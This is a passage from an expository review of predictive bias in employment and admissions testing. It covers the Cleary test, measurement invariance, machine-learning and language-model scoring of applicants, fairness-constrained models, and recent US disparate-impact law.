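Defining bias by measurement also has a drawback. According to the main theorem in the 2008 article, a test that treats equally able people alike will not be equally accurate for groups that differ in average ability. In the article's small example, all the candidates are suitable. In the lower group, 80 per cent have an ability of 1 and 20 per cent an ability of 2, and in the higher group the shares are reversed. The test wrongly rejects 16 per cent of people with an ability of 1 and 2 per cent of those with an ability of 2, whatever their group. It therefore rejects 13 per cent of the lower group and 5 per cent of the higher one, because more of the lower group are near the cutoff.

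They then simulated two equally large groups whose average ability differed by one standard deviation, with an employer accepting the top 5 or 25 per cent of scorers. Among people who deserved a place, the share accepted was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the lower-scoring group. Among people accepted, the share who deserved it was also lower in that group, by as much as 20 points when the test was less reliable. The authors worry that the higher share of mistaken acceptances could feed prejudice against the group.

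Separate cutoffs for each group could even out these rates, but most people would consider that unfair, and it is illegal in many places. Borsboom and colleagues suggest giving extra questions to everyone who scores near the cutoff, where most errors occur. This treats both groups the same and reduces errors, which would narrow the difference between the groups' rates but not remove it.

Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected and extended the theorem. The original had two inequalities reversed for groups that differ in the spread of ability. The conflict remains after the correction, and they showed that it arises even without bell curves or a straight-line relation between ability and scores, as long as abler people are more likely to pass and the distribution of ability belongs to a broad family of shapes.

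Not everyone accepts that prediction should come second. In another commentary on Borsboom's 2006 article, Michael Kane objected that the article ignored the social, political and ethical problems that arise when predictions fail for one group in hiring or admissions. If a test measured perfectly but underpredicted one group's job performance, members of that group would still miss out on jobs.

### The 2010 exchange

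In a debate on the same point in *Industrial and Organizational Psychology*, Adam Meade and Scott Tonidandel argued that the field relied too heavily on the Cleary test. Regression lines can differ between groups because of the test, the criterion or a variable missing from the equation, so Meade and Tonidandel wanted researchers to check measurement invariance as well.

Six commentaries followed. Paul Sackett and Philip Bobko discussed conceptual and technical difficulties in running and interpreting the analyses. Stephen Colarelli, Kyunghee Han and Chulguen Yang questioned how analysts define a group and decide who belongs to it. These choices affect checks of measurement as much as checks of prediction. Dan Putka and two colleagues asked when evidence of bias is a problem, and doubted that a step-by-step method could settle the question. Matthew Borneman proposed pooling studies by meta-analysis,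 which addresses low power but not a biased criterion.

An employer can check measurement first without performance ratings, so it can use data from all its applicants and not just the few it hired. But this check has a limitation much like the Cleary test's. An analyst has to assume that at least one question or section is fair and compare the rest with it. If every question lowered a group's scores by the same amount, the check would not detect the bias.

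### Testing both properties on real data

Measurement bias and prediction error can be only loosely connected. Austin and French (2020), in *Adjusting Group Intercept and Slope Bias in Predictive Equations*, used a questionnaire on confidence in mathematics to predict mathematics scores for 485,490 fifteen-year-olds in 68 countries and regions. In 32 of them, the questionnaire failed a check that equally confident students would give equal answers. Predictions from a common line were off by an average of 9 per cent in these 32 and 7.8 per cent overall, which implies roughly 7 per cent where the questionnaire passed. Most of the prediction error therefore came from something other than the failure of this check.

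Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) ran the closest test for American admissions in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*. They used Mattern and Patterson's published College Board tables, which cover 176 colleges, and assumed that one general ability underlies the three SAT sections. Luck affects a student's reading score, but it should be unrelated to luck on the mathematics and writing sections. They therefore replaced the reading score with the part of it that could be predicted from the other sections, a technique called two-stage least squares. This let them compare students of equal estimated ability as well as students with equal scores.

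| | Black and White students | Hispanic and White students |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score gap at equal ability (standard deviations) | -0.35 | -0.19 |
| Writing score gap at equal ability (standard deviations) | -0.02 | -0.02 |
| College grade gap at equal scores (grade points) | -0.19 | -0.10 |
| College grade gap at equal ability (grade points) | -0.17 | -0.09 |
| Cohorts with a significant grade gap at equal scores | 153 of 247 | 109 of 264 |
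| Cohorts with a significant grade gap at equal ability | 114 of 247 | 85 of 264 |

Culpepper and colleagues emphasise the intercept differences that were no longer statistically significant after the correction, but the average gaps shrank by only about a tenth. The loss of significance is probably due mostly to less precise estimates, and overprediction at the typical college barely changed.

Slope differences also remained at the level of ability in 61 of the 247 Black-White cohorts, using the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. That is about five times as many as chance would produce. The ordinary analysis found slope differences in 84 cohorts, but only 29 of these were among the 61, so the two methods often identify different colleges as having slope differences.

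The most striking result is in mathematics, where Black students scored on average a third of a standard deviation lower than White students of the same estimated ability. Culpepper and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the intercept differences, because cohorts with a significant mathematics gap were more likely to have a significant intercept difference too (66 per cent against 34 per cent). But both kinds of difference are easier to detect in larger cohorts, which could also produce this pattern. The effect should also run the other way, because a section that underestimates Black students' ability should raise their regression line and reduce overprediction.

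The gap could also arise without a fault in the mathematics section. The analysis assumes that the reading section is fair, so a reading section that overstated Black students' ability would give the same result. A real difference in mathematical skill, perhaps from unequal schooling, would also do so if one general ability can't represent it. Culpepper and colleagues raise this last possibility, and their check on the model gives some reason to take it seriously. At the 5 per cent threshold, the model failed in 37 of the 247 Black-White cohorts, where chance would produce about 12, and mathematics was the main source of the failures.

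## Will a machine-learning model trained on selection tests show predictive bias?

The studies so far tested whether scores from a fixed scoring method predicted equally well for everyone. An employer can also give an algorithm past hires' results on a battery of tests, along with their performance ratings, and have it search for the scoring formula that best predicts the ratings. A plain model is a machine-learning model trained only to predict the ratings, with no instruction about groups. Ordinary multiple regression is the simplest kind. A random forest is more flexible and averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether their ability score is at least 30.

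Analysts can apply the Cleary test to a machine-learning model much as they do to a selection test. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, point out that test questions correspond to a model's input variables, or features, and that scoring a test usually amounts to a simple linear model. To check for predictive bias, an analyst replaces the test score X with the model's prediction, preferably for people outside the training data.

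### If everyone is on the same line

Let X now stand for all of an applicant's results on the battery, G for the applicant's group and Y for later performance. E[Y | X] means the average performance of people with results X. A plain model f(X) with enough training data comes close to this average, because the average is the prediction with the smallest squared error. If expected performance given the whole battery is the same in both groups, the model has no predictive bias:

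1. E[Y | X, G] = E[Y | X] = f(X)
2. E[Y | f(X) = s, G] = E[f(X) | f(X) = s, G] = s

The first line combines the premise with the assumption that the model has learned the average. The second line concerns everyone in one group whose prediction is s. Their test results may differ widely, but people with each set of results perform at s on average, so together they also average s. Average performance therefore follows the line Y = s in both groups, and the Cleary test will find no difference in slope or intercept.

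Machine-learning researchers call this property calibration within groups, meaning that among people with a prediction of s, the average outcome is s, whatever their group. It is slightly stricter than Cleary's criterion. Two groups can share a regression line relating SAT scores to grades, but a score of 600 is not a calibrated prediction of grades because the two are on different scales.

A calibrated model, like an unbiased test, can have severe adverse impact. Suppose the focal group performs 0.3 standard deviations worse on average, and the model's validity is 0.3 in each group. Its predictions must then also average 0.3 lower for the focal group. Because the predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.3 on the performance scale, the two groups' predictions are a full standard deviation apart. A cutoff that admits 20 per cent of the reference group then admits 3 per cent of the focal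 group. With a validity of 0.5, the gap would be 0.6 standard deviations and the focal group's rate would be 7 per cent. Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that Richard Darlington worked out in 1971 that, under Cleary's criterion, the weaker the test, the more strongly its scores may correlate with group membership.

The proof's premise is also stronger than the traditional position, which allows for a lower intercept in the focal group. A lower intercept implies that a plain model will overpredict for that group.

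### When the lines differ

In an example with one test, the reference line is Y = 0.5X and the focal line is Y = -0.2 + 0.5X. Scores average 0 in the reference group and -0.8 in the focal group, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the focal group makes up 10 per cent of the training data. A regression without group membership gives Y = -0.02 + 0.51X. At the focal group's average score this predicts -0.43, but focal employees with that score average -0.60, so the model overpredicts their performance by 0.17. It underpredicts the reference group's performance by only 0.02. The average error is much larger for the focal group because that group supplies so little of the data.

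The same arithmetic gives an overprediction of about 0.19 for a focal group of this size if the gap between the lines is 0.23, which is typical for the GATB, and the score gap is 1.

The fitted slope of 0.51 is slightly steeper than the slope in either group. A low score is a weak sign that someone belongs to the focal group, and the regression exploits it. A flexible model with many features can do this far more thoroughly. Let p be the probability that a person with certain features belongs to the focal group. The most accurate prediction for that person, if the model has no group label, is a weighted average of the two lines, which lies 0.2 × p below the reference line. The errors are therefore:

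- overprediction for a focal applicant = 0.2 × (1 - p)
- underprediction for a reference applicant = 0.2 × p

The table gives the averages for each group.

| What the features reveal about group | Average p, focal applicants | Average p, reference applicants | Focal overprediction | Reference underprediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Only what the test score reveals | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
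| A good deal (hypothetical) | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 0 | none | none |

A model may still use race or sex after an employer deletes that column from the data. Wording, schools, addresses and hobbies may each be weak indicators of an applicant's group, but together they can identify it well. The better the features identify the group, the less predictive bias the model has, because it gives lower scores to applicants who resemble members of the focal group. A focal group applicant with the same ability as a reference applicant can lose up to 0.2 if their writing identifies their group.

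Developers do try to remove such signals. In *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection*, Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues (2023) describe six machine-learning projects from working selection systems. In one, the developers replaced the names of people, places and organisations in applicants' written answers with generic markers. In another, the developers trained the model on transcripts because recordings carry accent and pitch. Both steps remove obvious signals but leave applicants' word choice unchanged.

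A slope difference causes errors that change with an applicant's score. Suppose the groups have equal average scores, but the reference slope is 0.5 and the focal slope is 0.3. A common line fitted to data that are 10 per cent focal has a slope of 0.48, close to the reference group's. It predicts 0.96 for focal applicants who score 2, but they average 0.60. For those who score -2, the prediction is too low by the same 0.36. Predictions for reference applicants at those scores are off by only 0.04. If the employer weights the data so that both groups count equally, the slope becomes 0.40, which reduces the focal group's error at a score of 2 to 0.20 but raises the reference group's to 0.20.

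Adding group membership as a feature would not help a linear model here unless it also had the Cleary test's product term. A decision tree can do the equivalent by splitting people by group and then using scores differently in each group.

### Why findings on single tests may not carry over

The findings on predictive bias in regression probably carry over to a machine-learning model if the employer has only a few test scores for each applicant. Campion and Campion (2023), in *Machine learning applications to personnel selection*, an overview of a special journal issue on the subject, note that machine learning may predict little better than regression in large samples. A simple model trained on an ability test and a personality questionnaire will be close to an ordinary regression equation, so decades of research on regression lines apply to it. This is less clear when the model has hundreds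 of features or its training data come from an unusual set of people.

Most research on predictive bias examined one test at a time. A model trained on a full battery of tests has less of an omitted variables problem, so its intercept differences should tend to be smaller than those of a single test.

An added feature can shrink an intercept difference for two reasons. A measure of conscientiousness may shrink the difference because conscientious people perform better, while a feature drawn from writing style may do so only because it reveals who is in the focal group. The Cleary test gives the same result in both cases. An analyst can partly separate them by checking whether the feature predicts performance within each group, since a pure marker of group membership does not.

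Small groups are a harder problem. Developers often penalise large coefficients to stop a model from fitting chance patterns, and the penalty falls most heavily on patterns that appear in few people. In a sample of 1,000 employees, 100 of them focal, with slopes of 0.5 and 0.3 as before, a ridge regression penalty (a common method) that shrinks the overall slope by 9 per cent shrinks the difference between the slopes by 53 per cent. This happens even if the model has a feature that identifies the group perfectly. The model would estimate a slope difference of only about 0.09 instead of 0.2, and it would still overpredict the performance of high-scoring focal applicants.

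The tools that turn raw answers into features can also work less well for some groups. In the project that used recordings, Koenig and colleagues checked the speech-recognition software's transcripts against professional ones. The software got about 11 per cent of words wrong for speakers with an American accent, 18 per cent for those with an Indian accent and 21 per cent for those with a Chinese accent. They considered these differences small, but the extra errors add noise to a group's scores, which would flatten its regression line.

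Biased supervisor ratings do more harm to a model than to an ordinary test because the model learns from them how to score people. With an ordinary test, they distort the analyst's judgment of the test but don't change its scores. If supervisors underrate focal employees and the features reveal group membership, the model will reproduce the underrating and pass a Cleary test that uses the same ratings.

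Finally, employers train models on the people they hired but use them to score applicants. Suppose that in both groups performance equals 0.3 times a test score plus 0.3 times a quality that only interviewers see, plus chance. Interviewers hire reference applicants who are above average on that quality, but require focal applicants to be at least half a standard deviation above average. Focal employees then perform about 0.10 better than reference employees with the same test score, although applicants show no such difference. A Cleary test on the employees would show underprediction of the focal group. If focal applicants would really perform 0.10 worse than reference applicants with the same score, the test on employees would find no difference.

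### Cleary tests on algorithmic scores

In a doctoral dissertation, *Comparing the Validity & Fairness of Machine Learning to Regression*, Epistola (2022) ran the Cleary test on seven methods. The sample was 2,026 students at the US Army, Navy and Air Force academies, 64 per cent of them men. Most features were questionnaire scores on traits such as entitlement, competitiveness and willingness to help others. The criterion was the students' self-reported frequency of misconduct, such as skipping required events or making fun of someone's personal life. Epistola trained each model on three-quarters of the students and tested it on the rest, and repeated this with four different ways of splitting the data.

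None of the six machine-learning methods predicted misconduct better than regression did. Most had validities between 0.40 and 0.50, but the single decision tree had a validity of only 0.34. The table gives the Cleary test results for men and women. The two middle columns give the extra share of variance explained when the analyst allows different intercepts and then different slopes.

| Method | Added by different intercepts | Added by different slopes | Gap in predicted misconduct, men minus women (d) |
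|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | not significant | 0.5% | 0.44 |
| Ridge, lasso and elastic net (regression with penalties) | not significant | 0.5% | 0.44 |
| Extreme gradient boosting (trees that correct each other's errors) | not significant | 0.4% | 0.41 |
| Random forest | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.36 |
| Single decision tree | 0.5% | not significant | 0.30 |

If men's and women's predictions vary equally, half a per cent corresponds to a sizeable slope difference of about 0.15, for example 0.50 for one sex and 0.35 for the other. The slope difference was as large with regression as with any of the newer methods, so it probably comes from the questionnaires or the self-reports of misconduct, not from machine learning.

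The significance tests are less reliable than they seem. The 2,023 test cases come from four test sets of about 506 students, all drawn from the same 2,026 people, so many students probably appear more than once. The slope difference for regression is strong enough that it would likely remain significant after correcting for this.

That is less clear in Epistola's second study, which used the same students and more features. Validity rose to 0.53 for regression, and slope differences explained an additional 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of variance for every method except the random forest, which showed no significant bias. The 1,510 test cases combine three versions of the feature list, each tested on about 503 students. If these were the same 503 students each time, the evidence for a slope difference in the regression model is only a third as strong as reported and is not significant.

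Epistola concluded that the random forest was the most appropriate selection method in that study because it alone showed no bias. But the random forest had shown both kinds of bias in the first study, on the same people. Choosing whichever method shows no significant bias is a poor way to find an unbiased model, especially when the differences between methods are this small. In the third study, Epistola favoured ridge regression instead. The data for that study were invented for teaching human-resources students and included only 75 test cases, so the result isn't evidence about actual hiring.

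Koenig and colleagues tested a language model that scores transcripts of spoken answers. Interns and recent graduates at a large technology company recorded answers to five workplace scenarios, and 40 psychologists marked the answers for skills such as active listening and decision making. The model was trained to reproduce these marks. Its overall score correlated 0.12 with managers' ratings of job performance among 290 people whose answers were not in its training data. The Cleary test showed no significant slope or intercept differences by race or sex.

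This is weak evidence of equal prediction. The scored sample included only 29 Black and 52 Hispanic employees. If the 290 people with ratings had the same mix, about 70 were White, 200 Asian, 10 Hispanic and five or six Black. With that sample, a slope difference between White and Asian employees would have to be at least about 0.39, three times the model's slope, to be detected reliably. An intercept difference would have to be about as large. Asian employees scored half a standard deviation lower than White employees. If the two groups performed equally well, the model would underpredict Asian employees' ratings by about 0.06, far too small a difference to detect in this study.

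The proof about plain models doesn't cover this model, which was trained to imitate assessors rather than to predict performance. Nothing in its training pushes its scores towards calibration against managers' ratings. One of its two component models was also trained with a penalty for group differences. The model is best seen as a test with an automated marker and, as with any test, only data on later performance can show whether it predicts equally well for different groups.

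Another project in the same article came closer to a plain model. An international online retailer trained models directly on its warehouse workers' outcomes, using a simulation of warehouse tasks and questions about work history. It had records for 86,253 workers, but 50 to 70 per cent of the data on each outcome were missing. Among 3,584 workers whose data were not used in training the models, predicted productivity correlated 0.17 with actual productivity. The retailer checked the new scores for adverse impact, and data on this scale would also support a serious Cleary test. With 37 per cent women, the 3,584 workers would be enough to detect a slope difference of about 0.10 between men and women. Using predictions for all 35,842 workers with productivity records, each made by a model trained without that worker's data, would reduce the detectable difference to about 0.03.

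The retailer, however, built separate models for turnover, productivity and work quality and combined them with weights of 7, 2 and 1 because it cared most about keeping workers. The combined score correlated 0.09 with productivity. Such a score doesn't estimate any single outcome, so it could predict turnover equally well for two groups and still be a biased predictor of productivity. Many employers will want similar compromises, and the plain-model proof would apply only to the separate models, not to the combined score.

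*Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) reviewed nearly twenty studies published since 2016 and concluded that machine learning predicts job performance as well as or better than existing procedures, without increasing adverse impact. Its table of key findings has a row for group differences in scores but none for predictive bias. Campion also writes that machine learning is "incapable of subjectivity and bias". That is fair if it means that a model gives identical answers the same score, which tired interviewers don't do. But a consistent model can still show predictive bias. The common line in the earlier example is consistent, and it overpredicts one group's performance by 0.17 every time.

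Some studies report errors by group without testing predictive bias. In *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations*, Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal (2020) trained models to rate the confidence and positive emotion of 810 job seekers from the US, the UK, India and elsewhere. They compared the models' ratings with the average opinion of at least five human raters per video. The errors differed little by race and sex, with one borderline exception for race, so the models reproduced the raters' opinions about equally well for each group. The study did not test whether people who looked confident on video went on to do better work, or whether this was equally true in every group.

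### Language models that score applicants

An employer can now skip training a model and ask a general-purpose language model to mark each application out of 100. The language model has never seen the employer's performance ratings, so there is no reason to expect its marks to be calibrated for anyone. The marks could track performance in one group and barely relate to it in another. To find out, the employer would have to store the marks, ideally without using them to hire, wait for performance ratings and run the Cleary test. If a fifth of the employees belong to the focal group, the employer would need about 4,900 people to detect a slope difference of 0.1 reliably. A difference of that size matters because, when the marks correlate with performance at only about 0.2, it could mean that the score is twice as informative for one group as for the other.

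An auditor can send a model two copies of the same résumé, one with a name common among White Americans and one with a name common among Black Americans, and compare the marks. This shows whether the name itself affects the mark, which matters a great deal for discrimination law and for the applicant, but it can't show whether the model has predictive bias because it doesn't measure anyone's performance. The common-line model would pass the audit, since it has no information about names, and would still overpredict the focal group's performance. A model that used names to work out who was in the focal group, as in the last row of the earlier table, would fail the audit but have no predictive bias.

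Applicants can use AI too. Campion warns that it may come to write much of what candidates submit, and thinks there are still more open questions than answers about this. If a chatbot makes weak and strong candidates sound alike, their answers will predict performance less well, and a model trained on answers that people wrote themselves will give too much weight to polished writing. If one group uses chatbots more than another, its regression line will probably be flatter than the other group's, even if the two lines were the same when the employer trained the model.

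## Does adjusting a model to narrow group differences create predictive bias?

A plain model trained on an unbiased battery of tests has no predictive bias, but it may still select one group at a much lower rate than another. Some employers therefore use a fairness-constrained model, which predicts performance while keeping the gap between groups' scores or selection rates within a limit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, argue that adjusting a model this way creates predictive bias "as a mathematical certainty".

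### Why employers adjust their models

In the United States, rejected applicants can sue over adverse impact even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court established this in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where the company had required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, neither of which was significantly related to doing the job well. In 1991 Congress added the rule to Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

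Adding points to one group's scores would be the simplest way to close a gap, but Congress banned that in 1991. Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023), in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, warn that many computer science methods for narrowing gaps are probably illegal in American hiring because the finished model uses each applicant's group or each group has its own model. Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, say the same of standardising men's and women's results separately. Developers of fairness-constrained models therefore use group labels only in training. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a psychologist who checks past employees' results for adverse impact when choosing tests and weights, then scores every applicant by the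 same formula.

These rules were changing in 2026. In April 2025 President Trump had told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a legal opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, went further in June 2026. It calls the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, unconstitutional, and it presumes that aptitude tests are job-related, so an employer would rarely have to prove that a test predicts performance. It also treats race-neutral steps as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. On that reading, an employer that adds a fairness constraint in order to hire more Black applicants discriminates against other applicants, even if the model never receives anyone's race.

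The opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action in July, and according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith. As of early December 2026, the EEOC does not appear to have published its planned withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines.

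Even if it does, disparate-impact liability will remain in the statute. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it, and that some states and cities are adding their own requirements, such as bias audits of automated hiring tools. An employer could therefore be sued over an unadjusted model's adverse impact or over an adjustment made to avoid that impact.

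### The best possible trade-off

Suppose an employer has a fixed number of places and wants the best-performing hires it can get, but must hire at least a certain number of focal applicants. The model doesn't know who belongs to the focal group, but it can estimate each applicant's probability of belonging from their test results. Zhang and colleagues prove that the employer can do no better than to rank applicants by this score:

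adjusted score = E[Y | X] + λ × Pr(G = 1 | X)

E[Y | X] is the plain model's prediction for someone with test results X, and Pr(G = 1 | X) is the probability that such a person belongs to the focal group. The multiplier λ (lambda) is how much expected performance the employer will give up to hire one more person from the focal group.

Each person hired adds their expected performance to the total and, on average, Pr(G = 1 | X) to the number of focal hires. If the employer values each focal hire at an extra λ, an applicant's total value is the adjusted score, and the employer maximizes total value by hiring the applicants with the highest adjusted scores. It can raise λ until it meets the required selection-rate ratio. Any other hiring rule that uses the same test results and yields higher expected performance must then have a lower ratio.

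Some focal applicants lose from the adjustment because λ multiplies the probability of belonging to the focal group, not actual membership. Suppose that in both groups performance equals 0.4 times an ability score plus 0.3 times an unrelated conscientiousness score, plus chance. A fifth of applicants belong to the focal group, which averages 0.8 lower on ability and the same on conscientiousness. The probability of belonging to the focal group is then 29 per cent for an applicant with an ability score of -1, 15 per cent at 0, and 4 per cent at 2.

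Dana, who is Black, scores 1.5 on ability and 0 on conscientiousness, for an expected performance of 0.60. Evan, who is White, scores 0 and 1.8, for an expected performance of 0.54. A plain model ranks Dana first. With λ set to 1, Dana's adjusted score is 0.65, because few Black applicants in this example have such a high ability score. Evan's is 0.69. If only one place is left, Evan gets it, even though the adjustment was meant to help Black applicants.

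If the employer could legally add λ to the score of every actual member of the focal group, Dana would get the full bonus and Evan none. Every focal applicant whom the plain model selected would keep their place. The ban on group-specific scoring therefore causes such displacement, because it forces the model to infer who belongs to which group.

### Why predictive bias follows

Consider everyone with the same adjusted score, and suppose that the battery as a whole predicts equally well for both groups. Their expected performance is the adjusted score minus λ × Pr(G = 1 | X), so those who received the largest bonuses will perform worst. Focal applicants received larger bonuses on average, because people with a high probability of belonging to a group are more often members of it. At the same adjusted score, focal employees will therefore perform worse than reference employees by:

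overprediction = λ × D

D is the difference between the two groups' average probabilities among people with that adjusted score. The bias grows with the multiplier and with how well the test results distinguish the groups.

A linear model can only approximate the adjusted score, which it does by giving less weight to the tests on which the groups differ most. The table shows this for the ability and conscientiousness example, where the employer keeps the weight on conscientiousness at 0.3, lowers the weight on ability, and sets a cutoff that admits 30 per cent of reference applicants.

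| Weight on ability | Gap in scores (d) | Ratio of selection rates | Validity | Overprediction of focal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (plain model) | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

To satisfy the four-fifths rule, the employer has to ignore the ability test almost completely. The focal group's regression line is then a quarter of a standard deviation below the reference group's, about the same gap as for Black workers in the GATB studies. The slopes stay equal, so the adjustment creates only an intercept difference.

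Halving the weight on ability reduces validity very little, because validity changes slowly near its maximum, but it already creates an overprediction of 0.11. An employer that checks only whether validity has held up will miss the overprediction. A plaintiff might offer the half-weight model as the less harmful alternative that the law calls for. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, an alternative must be *equally* effective, so even the small loss of validity could defeat the claim.

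The argument has an exception when there is only one test. As long as the adjusted score rises with the test score, people with the same adjusted score have the same test score, so D is zero. The adjustment also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it cannot reduce adverse impact. The Cleary test may still show a difference, because the adjusted scores now have a curved relationship with performance and the test fits a straight line to each group's part of the curve. Zhang and colleagues illustrate predictive bias with a single unbiased test. The difference in their example comes only from fitting straight lines, except at the highest multiplier, where the adjusted score falls as the test score rises over part of the range.

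### The simulation and the company data

To see how often this happens with realistic batteries, Zhang and colleagues simulated White and Black applicants with five predictors: biographical data, cognitive ability, conscientiousness, integrity and a structured interview. They trained fairness-constrained models on 1,000 to 5,000 simulated employees and applied the Cleary test to 1,000 new people. They varied the selection rate from 10 to 80 per cent, the required ratio between the groups' selection rates from 0.5 to 1, and the size of the group gaps on the predictors. They also compared two algorithms, which brought the number of combinations to 216, and ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 4,320 runs.

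| Result of the Cleary test | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Group and product terms together improved the fit significantly | 89.6% |
| Significant group coefficient (intercept) | 82.7% |
| Significant product coefficient (slope) | 10.7% |

The group coefficient averaged -0.35, so a common line would usually overpredict Black employees' performance. Bias was greater when the required ratio was stricter and when the employer hired a smaller share of applicants. The choice of algorithm and the amount of training data made little difference, as one would expect if the bias comes from what the model is trained to predict rather than how well it learns.

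Slope differences appeared only about twice as often as expected by chance. That fits the linear example above, though a test on 1,000 people would also miss most modest slope differences.

Zhang and colleagues do not report in the main article how often plain models failed the same test, so the 89.6 per cent does not measure how often the adjustment created bias. If the simulated Black employees performed worse than their five scores implied, the plain models would have overpredicted their performance too. But a plain model's bias would not grow as the required ratio rises, so at least that growth comes from the adjustment.

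The loss of validity was similar to that in the linear example. For an employer hiring 30 per cent of applicants, validity fell from 0.48 to 0.37 as the required ratio rose from 0.3 to 0.7. At ratios of 0.7 or more, the constrained model rejected over 20 per cent of the minority applicants whom the plain model had selected.

That is a serious loss for those applicants, but the group gains many more places than it loses. Suppose a fifth of applicants are Black, the plain model's ratio is 0.3, and the employer hires 30 per cent of all applicants. It hires about 10 of every 100 Black applicants under the plain model and about 22 under a constrained model with a ratio of 0.7. If it drops a fifth of the original 10, two applicants lose a place and 14 gain one. Those who lose tend to be like Dana, with their strongest results on the tests with the largest group gaps.

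Zhang and colleagues also used test results from applicants for entry-level jobs at a Fortune 500 company, where the groups' performance differed by only 0.11 standard deviations. Predictive bias was still common but smaller than in the simulation. Slope differences were more pronounced, with a flatter line for minority employees. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble inferring the group of high performers. The flatter line could also have been present in the company's tests or ratings before any adjustment, and a comparison with the plain model would show whether it was. We can't tell from one company which pattern is typical.

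### Is it a mathematical certainty?

The ranking formula holds whether or not the tests are biased. Concluding that adjusting creates predictive bias also requires assuming that people with the same results on the whole battery perform equally well whichever group they belong to.

Zhang and colleagues state the premise for each predictor separately, which is not enough. Suppose two unrelated tests each have a slope of 0.3, and the focal group scores 0.5 lower on both and performs 0.15 lower. Each test alone correctly predicts the 0.15 performance gap and has no predictive bias. Together they predict a gap of 0.30, so the reference group's equation underpredicts the focal group's performance by 0.15. The example also contradicts their statement that a linear model never shows predictive bias if its predictors have none. Here, narrowing the gap in scores would make the predictions less biased.

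To allow for this, let δ (delta) be how much better focal employees perform than reference employees with identical results on the whole battery. If δ is the same for everyone, the performance gap at a given adjusted score is:

focal minus reference performance = δ × (1 − D) − λ × D

The first term is the plain model's predictive bias, and the second is the effect of the adjustment. The table assumes a D of 0.3, which would require features that reveal a good deal about group membership.

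| Focal employees with the same test results perform | Plain model | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 better | underprediction of 0.14 | overprediction of 0.01 | overprediction of 0.16 |
| equally well | none | overprediction of 0.15 | overprediction of 0.30 |
| 0.2 worse | overprediction of 0.14 | overprediction of 0.29 | overprediction of 0.44 |

The adjustment always pushes towards overprediction of the group it favours, so it reduces predictive bias only if the plain model underpredicts that group's performance, and only up to a point. The "mathematical certainty" therefore depends on the disputed evidence about regression lines. For Black workers, most of that evidence points to overprediction, which an adjustment would increase. Studies disagree about the direction for Hispanic workers, so an adjustment might reduce or increase the bias. The clearest case for an adjustment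 is women's college grades, which the usual predictors underpredict at nearly every college in the College Board data.

Even when an adjustment could help, a rule about selection rates will not produce the right amount. The employer raises λ until the ratio of selection rates reaches, say, 0.8. The λ needed for that depends on the gap in test scores and the selection rate, while the λ that would remove the underprediction depends on δ. An employer that wants unbiased predictions would do better to estimate each group's regression line and correct the model for the difference, although using group membership to do that would raise the same legal problem.

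Biased ratings can make a Cleary test misleading. Suppose that employees with the same test results perform equally well in both groups, but supervisors rate focal employees 0.2 too low. If D is again 0.3, a plain model trained on the ratings will underpredict the focal group's true performance by 0.06, because it gives lower scores to applicants who resemble that group. Setting λ to 0.2 exactly cancels the supervisors' error and gives everyone the score they would have received from accurate ratings. But a Cleary test that uses the ratings will show the corrected model overpredicting focal performance by 0.2, so an analyst who trusts the ratings would reject the better model.

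That possibility does not justify every adjustment, because at a λ of 1 the same model would overpredict the focal group's true performance by 0.24. Defending an adjustment as a correction for biased ratings therefore requires an estimate of the rating bias. Evidence from objective measures suggests that, for Black workers, this bias is much smaller than the full gap in ratings.

### Other ways of narrowing the gap

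Rottman and colleagues, who all work for the video-interview company HireVue, developed a method called multipenalty optimisation. They train the model with a penalty that grows with the difference between groups' scores, which lowers accuracy somewhat when doing so narrows the gap enough. They compared it with iterative predictor removal, which repeatedly drops features that both widen the gap and lower validity. In recorded interviews from real applicants, both methods narrowed group differences while maintaining validity, and multipenalty optimisation worked better.

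This result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result. A transcript gives a model hundreds or thousands of features, many of them nearly interchangeable, so the model can often avoid the ones that separate the groups with little loss of accuracy. Rottman and colleagues give the example of the phrase "my husband", which could raise an applicant's score merely because women at a company receive higher ratings. Removing the phrase narrows the gap without discarding information about the applicant's ability.

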